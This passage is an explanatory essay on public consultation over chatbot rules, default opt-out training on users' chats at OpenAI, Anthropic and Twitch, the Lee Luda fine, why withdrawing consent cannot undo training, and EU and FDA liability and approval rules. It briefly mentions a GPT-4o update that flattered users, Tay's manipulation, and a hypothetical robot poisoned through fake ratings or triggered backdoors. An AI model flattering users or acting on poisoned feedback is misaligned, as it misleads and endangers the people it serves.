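Recruiting people directly reduces some of the problems of an open audience. No participant in these studies could dominate the results as Cobot's most active trainer did. Fake accounts are also less of a threat, because someone who wants to influence the result can't simply sign up many times.

Sampling doesn't eliminate self-selection, since people can decline to take part. It also provides little information about small groups. A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate the share of the population that supports a rule to within about three percentage points. But if 1% of the population uses a screen reader, the sample will include only about ten of them. A developer who wants to know what screen reader users need should recruit more of them, even though the sample will then no longer match the population.

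Consultation can also bring in knowledge that a company lacks. Anthropic's constitution discouraged discrimination but did not mention accessibility, and members of the public supplied a rule about it. Huang and colleagues note that people disproportionately harmed by a technology are well placed to recognise that harm.

The other main argument is legitimacy. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, summarises deliberative democracy as the idea that people affected by a policy have a right to discuss it and to understand the reasons for it. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's related argument that people may accept principles they disagree with if the process that produced them was fair.

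### Consultation without power

Critics of participation in AI doubt that consultations like these meet that standard. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses public involvement to make a system look fairer or more democratic than it is. They distinguish consultation, which can be brief and leave the organisation in control, from participation as justice, which requires lasting relationships and a real share of control.

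In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues see more promise in participation, but they also ask who benefits from it and warn that companies can co-opt it. They distinguish participation from inclusion, and Huang and colleagues apply this distinction to the millions of people whose writing appears in training data. These people are included in the system but have no meaningful say in how it turns out.

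The critics' argument partly fits these cases. Participants helped decide how a chatbot should answer, but not whether a company should build it, who could buy it or what it could be used for. Huang and colleagues concede that their method leaves out such decisions and could distract from them. They also avoid claiming that the participants spoke for the whole American public.

The developers reply that they are at an early stage. OpenAI calls its consultation a first iteration and admits that a heavily automated process may not seem legitimate. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company was still working out how to use democratic input but that "the commitment is very real". OpenAI released participants' responses, as did Huang and colleagues, so outsiders can check, for example, which principles the public constitution would have included with a lower cut-off. This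 makes it harder for staff to misrepresent the public's views, but a company can still ignore them.

Making every result binding would cause other problems. If participants' rankings had been binding, OpenAI might have had to allow political messages tailored to individuals, even though participants were never asked to weigh the risk of mass manipulation. A sample of 1,000 people also can't represent everyone the rules affect, and participants may not know what a model can reliably do.

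A company could give up some control by letting an independent body choose the questions and the sample, and by asking participants to approve the final wording before training begins. It could also agree in advance to adopt the result on matters where mistakes are easy to reverse, such as a chatbot's default tone, and to publish its reasons for rejecting any proposal on other matters. Participants would then know from the start which of their decisions were binding.

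## Consent, responsibility and the law

The people who joined these consultations knew that a company wanted their views, whereas most people whose chats or clicks are used to train a chatbot have only left on a setting that allows this.

### Default settings at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. The company's *Data controls FAQ* says users who opt out can still keep their chat history.

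Anthropic used to train on people's chats with Claude only if they opted in. It switched to an opt-out system in September 2025. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. New users see the choice when they sign up, but training is on by default, according to Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI*.

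The two companies' defaults are now similar:

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | On for Free, Plus and Pro | On for Free, Pro and Max |
| What opting out covers | New conversations | New chats, and stored chats in future training runs |
| Business accounts | Off | Off for Enterprise |

ChatGPT users can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but OpenAI promises only to exclude new ones (*What if I want to keep my history on*). Organisations that use OpenAI's business products have a more protective default, because the company doesn't train on their feedback or data unless they opt in, which they can do separately for each project.

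Opting out of training doesn't exclude all of a user's data. Anthropic may still train its safety systems on conversations flagged for review, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. It keeps chats for 30 days if the user hasn't allowed training. The 2025 change introduced a five-year retention period, which also applies to feedback on Claude's replies, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*. OpenAI's 2025 policy allowed it to train on a whole conversation if a user who had opted out rated one of the replies. A user could easily click thumbs-down without realising that.

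When training on users' chats is on by default, it is hard to tell who has agreed. Suppose that of 1,000 users, 100 want to contribute, 600 don't mind and 300 object, but only one in five of those who object finds the setting. The developer then trains on 940 people's chats, and 240 of those people, about a quarter, would have refused if asked. If the default were "off" and half of those who want to contribute switched it on, the developer would have only 50 people's chats. Those 50 would also be an unusual group, so an opt-in system can make the training data less representative of the audience. A developer could reduce this problem by asking every user directly, with neither answer preselected.

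Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent. A company can instead rely on its "legitimate interests", but it must weigh these against the user's, and the user has a right to object. An opt-out setting can therefore be lawful in the EU even though the people it covers have not consented.

### Twitch's opt-out for generative AI

On 12 August 2026 Twitch, Amazon's streaming site, added an account setting called Training for Generative AI. Twitch's announcement, quoted in TechRadar's *‘If it was opt in, nobody would opt in’*, said that turning the setting off would stop Amazon from training generative models on a channel's content. That content includes streams and their chat, recordings, clips, and the text and images on the channel's page. The setting was on by default.

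Mike Minton, Twitch's chief product officer, explained the default on a live stream that day: "If it was opt-in, nobody would opt in." If his guess was right, most people who leave the setting on have not chosen to contribute. Within hours, nearly 14,000 people had backed a request to make the setting opt-in, according to Engadget's *How to stop Twitch from training AI on your streams*. Minton replied that almost every service has such settings on by default and that Twitch was unusual in offering an opt-out at all. Google, for example, trains its models on some YouTube videos and gives channel owners no way to refuse. To allow training by other companies, however, certain rights holders had to turn on a setting themselves, according to YouTube's *Allow third-party training* as of March 2025.

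Viewers have less control than streamers. When someone types in another person's chat, the channel owner's setting determines whether Amazon can train on the message. Twitch has no plans to label channels by their owners' choices, according to Aftermath's *Twitch Says Quiet Part Out Loud*, so a viewer can't check before typing. Even if 90% of channels had opted out, a viewer who chatted in 20 random channels would have an 88% chance of posting in at least one where Amazon can train on the messages (1 − 0.9²⁰). On a channel as busy as Neuro-sama's, one setting covers the messages of thousands of viewers.

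This rule may exist because a chat log is hard to follow with some people's messages missing, but Twitch could have accepted the gaps and excluded messages from anyone who had opted out. Twitch also has no clear policy for people who appear on camera. When a viewer asked about streams that include people who have opted out, Minton called it "a good question" and had no answer, according to BGR's *New Twitch Controversy Proves One Big Thing About AI*. Twitch did not email users about the setting, partly because not everyone reads email.

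The setting restricts only Amazon's training of models that generate text, sound, images or video. Twitch still uses AI for captions, recommendations and moderation. The setting also doesn't cover streamers who save the chat to train a character of their own.

It is unclear whether Amazon had already trained on Twitch content. TechSpot's *Twitch finally gives streamers AI training opt out* reports that it had done so for years. Minton said that Twitch had not been training models and that he didn't know what Amazon had done. Twitch promises only to exclude opted-out content from future training. LiveReacting's *Twitch AI Training Setting Is On by Default* (2026), an article from a company that sells streaming software, found no process for withdrawing content from earlier training.

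Twitch changed two legal documents on the day it introduced the setting. It added a sentence to its Privacy Notice about using data to develop generative AI. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an automated log of such changes, listed the addition the next day. In the Terms of Service, the licence to use streamers' content had covered "monetizing the Twitch Services" and now covers the business of Twitch "and/or its affiliates", which include Amazon.

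Eight days later the streamer Warren Pandiscia filed a class action against Twitch and Amazon in California. *Twitch rewrote its licence terms the day it revealed AI training* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he cites the new wording as evidence that the old terms did not permit AI training. Pandiscia also notes that the old licence ended when a streamer deleted the content, and that AI training was not among the listed exceptions. LiveReacting is more cautious, noting that the Terms never mention AI and that Twitch has not linked the new wording to the setting. Companies often broaden their terms for several reasons at once, but if the old licence already covered Amazon's training, it is unclear why Twitch needed to extend it to affiliates.

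By 7 September Twitch had not changed its help article on the setting. Garbage Day's *What the heck is TwitchCon now?* (2026) reports that chief executive Dan Clancy left generative AI out of his keynote at the company's TwitchCon convention in November.

### The Lee Luda case

South Korea fined Scatter Lab, a start-up, for relying on vague consent to train a chatbot. The company ran apps that analysed people's messages on KakaoTalk to tell them about their relationships. It used these messages to build Lee Luda, a chatbot with the character of a 20-year-old student, and released it in December 2020. Users soon noticed that Lee Luda made hateful remarks about minorities and sometimes revealed what looked like real people's names and addresses. Scatter Lab withdrew it within a month.

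In April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, then about $93,000. The commission found that the company had trained its chatbot, Lee Luda, on some 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 people without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. Lee Luda picked its replies from a store of about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties.

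Scatter Lab argued that users had consented because the apps' privacy policies mentioned "developing new services" and users accepted those policies by logging in. The commission rejected this argument. Someone who uploads a conversation to learn whether a partner likes them could not reasonably expect a chatbot to repeat it to strangers. The partner wrote half of the conversation and may never have seen the app, much like a Twitch viewer when somebody else's setting governs their message.

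The decision has no legal force outside South Korea, but its reasoning would be a problem for any company whose terms mention only "improving our services". Pandiscia similarly argues that, in contract law, permission for one purpose doesn't extend to another. The fine was a weak deterrent, at about 15 US cents for each person whose messages the company had used.

### Why withdrawing consent doesn't undo training

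Scatter Lab could delete a sentence from Lee Luda's store of replies, and the chatbot would never repeat it. Removing a message's effect on a model's weights is much harder. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting?* states that if a user opts out, their data stays in models Anthropic has already trained and in training that has already started.

A developer can't simply subtract one person's contribution, because each training step depends on the steps before it. Let g(A, w) be the change that example A makes to a model whose weights are w. Starting from weights w₀, a developer trains on Marta's message A and then on somebody else's message B:

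w₁ = w₀ + g(A, w₀)

w₂ = w₁ + g(B, w₁)

Subtracting Marta's step from the result leaves w₀ + g(B, w₁). A model that had never seen her message would have weights w₀ + g(B, w₀). The two differ because her message changed what the model learned from B.

Suppose the model has a single weight, which starts at 0, and each example moves it halfway to that example's target. Marta's target is 10 and the other person's is 0. The weight goes to 5 after Marta's example, then to 2.5 after the other person's. Subtracting Marta's step of 5 gives −2.5, but without her message the weight would have stayed at 0. In a real model, billions of weights interact in this way over many thousands of steps. The developer can remove her influence exactly only by returning to a copy from before her message and repeating all the later training.

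Developers can prepare for deletion requests by splitting the data into, say, ten parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers. A deletion request then requires retraining only one of the ten. However, each model learns from a tenth of the data, which usually makes it worse. Quicker methods adjust a finished model to suppress what it learned from particular examples, but it is difficult to show that they have removed all of it.

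A person's influence on a model largely disappears once the company retires that model and replaces it with one trained from scratch on data that excludes that person's chats. Some influence may remain if each new version starts from the weights of the last.

European law doesn't require a company to undo training when someone withdraws consent, because withdrawal doesn't make earlier, lawful processing unlawful. The position is different if the company never had valid permission. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app company, on terms that made it delete both users' photos and the face-recognition models it had developed with them. Deleting a model is drastic because it also destroys what everyone else contributed, but it removes the advantage the company gained from the data.

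### Who answers for what a crowd taught

Suppose a company sells a cooking robot that learns from all its owners' ratings. Most owners give high ratings to quick meals. A few people use 40 fake accounts to give the robot high ratings whenever it doesn't pause for a hand near the knife. After an update, the robot cuts a dinner guest.

There is a strong case for holding the company responsible. It chose to let ratings affect a safety behaviour, when it could have made the pause a fixed rule. It is also the only party that sees all the ratings together, and it profits from them. Developers have had little excuse for not expecting hostile input since 2016, when users manipulated Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting offensive messages.

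The main objection to holding the company alone responsible is that no filter catches everything. A company liable for everything bad its system learned from feedback might close its feedback channels or discard ratings from anyone who rates unusually, and sincere people with uncommon needs would then lose their influence. People who used fake accounts to mislead the system would also remain free to try again.

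Those people meant to make the robot dangerous, which is a good reason to blame them, but they may be impossible to identify or unable to pay damages. It would also be difficult to prove that their ratings caused the injury, because the honest owners liked speed and their ratings had the same effect on the robot. The honest owners contributed to the accident, but blaming them would be unfair because they could not have known what their ratings would teach the robot. Intent would be easier to prove against a protest campaign that publicly announces that it aims to damage AI systems.

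The most convincing answer is to hold both the company and the manipulators responsible but separate compensation from blame. The company pays the guest, who had no part in this, and then recovers what it can from the manipulators. The company still has a reason to improve its safeguards, and the guest doesn't have to identify the people behind 40 anonymous accounts.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

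For physical injuries, the EU's new Product Liability Directive comes close to this answer. It replaces a directive from 1985 and explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. Under the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. The company therefore can't defend itself by pointing out that nobody programmed the robot to ignore hands.

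Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, which would include the robot's training. The company also cannot reduce what it owes the guest by blaming the manipulators, although national law may let it recover money from them. If the injured person is an owner who carelessly put a hand under the knife, the court can reduce the compensation.

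A manufacturer may still have one defence, which is that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the manufacturer controlled the product. This would be hard to argue for the robot, because a simple test with a dummy hand would have found the problem. It could be easier to argue for a backdoor that appears only after an obscure trigger. Member states may limit this defence, so the outcome could vary between countries.

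Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they presume that the product was defective. This gives the company a reason to keep records of who rated what and when each update happened. These records contain personal data that users may want deleted, so the company has to decide how long to keep them and in how much detail.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy, so it would not apply to a planted recommendation that cost someone their savings or to Lee Luda's disclosure of people's addresses. Chatbots are also a difficult case because the directive doesn't treat information as a product, so courts will have to decide whether a harmful sentence is a defect in the software or just information.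 The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI and fault, which might have helped with some of these claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new directive into national law. The new rules apply to products that go on the market after that date, while the 1985 rules continue to cover older ones. An older product that keeps learning could come under the new rules, because the directive treats a product as new if continued learning has substantially modified it. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't use the directive against a private company and has to rely on existing national law. Judges should interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

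### When a learning system needs fresh approval

Liability law applies after somebody is hurt. Other laws require checks before a system goes on sale, which raises the question of how long the approval lasts if the system keeps changing.

The EU's AI Act requires such checks for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. One of Article 15's two provisions on learning from an audience covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a hiring tool that learns from recruiters' choices may rarely show them applicants over 50. Recruiters can't choose applicants they never see, so the tool gets no evidence that it was wrong to leave them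 out. The same can happen with Botto's taste model.

The article also requires protection against data poisoning where appropriate. The wording refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties", which clearly includes someone who breaks into a database. It is less clear whether it includes a customer who uses the normal rating button dishonestly, since the developer invited the customer's ratings. The purpose of the rule suggests that it should.

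Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning, the term excludes changes that the developer planned and described in the documents for the first assessment. For example, the hiring tool's developer could plan for monthly retraining on recruiters' choices and specify limits on how far its accuracy may differ between age groups. If recruiters' feedback then pushed the tool outside those limits, the change would fall outside the developer's plan.

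According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already applies the same idea to medical devices. In 2022 Congress allowed it to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device, so that the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assess their benefits and risks.

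Suppose an app helps doctors recognise skin cancer and learns from their corrections. Its plan allows an update only if the new version detects at least 90% of cancers and correctly clears at least 85% of harmless spots. A version that detects 95% of cancers but clears only 80% of harmless spots can't be released, even if the doctors who use it prefer it. If the plan covered only adults, using the app on children would need a new application.

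The plan also needs a fixed baseline. If each version could be half a percentage point less accurate than the one before, ten updates could lower accuracy by five points while each stayed within the limit.

Plans of this kind suit a device with one measurable task. A chatbot's audience can teach it things that nobody anticipated, so a plan would have to limit the results of training instead of describing what it might learn. Such limits are hard to set in advance. For example, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and a plan based on the tests it ran beforehand would probably have allowed that update.

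In any case, few of these rules apply to a general chatbot:

| Rule | Does it apply to a general chatbot? |
|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Yes, as software, but only for certain kinds of harm |
| AI Act, Articles 15 and 43 | Only when the chatbot is part of a high-risk system, such as one for screening job applicants |
| AI Act rules for general-purpose models | Yes, but they don't require approval before release or after an update |
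| FDA change plans | Only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose |

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against attack and report serious incidents. It also bans AI systems, including chatbots, from using manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. But a company doesn't need to ask a regulator before retraining a chatbot on its users' reactions every few hours, as Cursor does with its coding model.

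### What contributors are owed

Telling people that their input will be used for training is the easiest obligation to justify, because it takes little effort and people can't use their other rights without it. Good notice would come before people type or click, and would reach everyone whose words enter training. A label on each Twitch channel would do this for viewers, and a chatbot could display a short notice beside the thumbs buttons if a click puts the whole conversation into training.

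Credit makes sense when a contribution is recognisable. Someone whose picture others breed on Picbreeder, or whose rule ends up in a chatbot's constitution, could reasonably want their name on it. A person who pressed a button once, as millions of others did, has less to gain from being named, and a public list of raters would reveal who had used the product and perhaps what they thought.

A person's claim to payment also depends on how much they contribute. Pandiscia's complaint accuses the companies of using streamers as "free training stock" and argues that the streamers lost money or property as a result, according to Engadget's *Twitch and Amazon hit with lawsuit for training AI with streamers' content*. A streamer produces hours of material that a company might otherwise have to license, while a single rating is worth very little. If a company shared $10 million a year equally among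 100 million users, each would receive ten cents. Paying for each rating would also reward people for clicking quickly and opening more accounts, which would make the feedback worse. It may be fairer to pay the few who contribute a great deal and give everyone else a shared benefit, such as free access or a public copy of the data with personal details removed.

Some people may care more about having a say. Twitch's users had one in that the company read their complaints. Mary Kish, its head of community, who had opted her own channel out, told them that the number of people who opted out would help her team show that the community did not want AI. But Twitch kept the setting on by default, and the public consultations on chatbots' rules were also advisory. Giving contributors real power over everything a system learns would be impractical, and it would raise all the problems of combining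 votes from people who disagree. A company could more easily grant them a narrower right by asking before it uses their input for a new purpose and leaving out anyone who doesn't answer.
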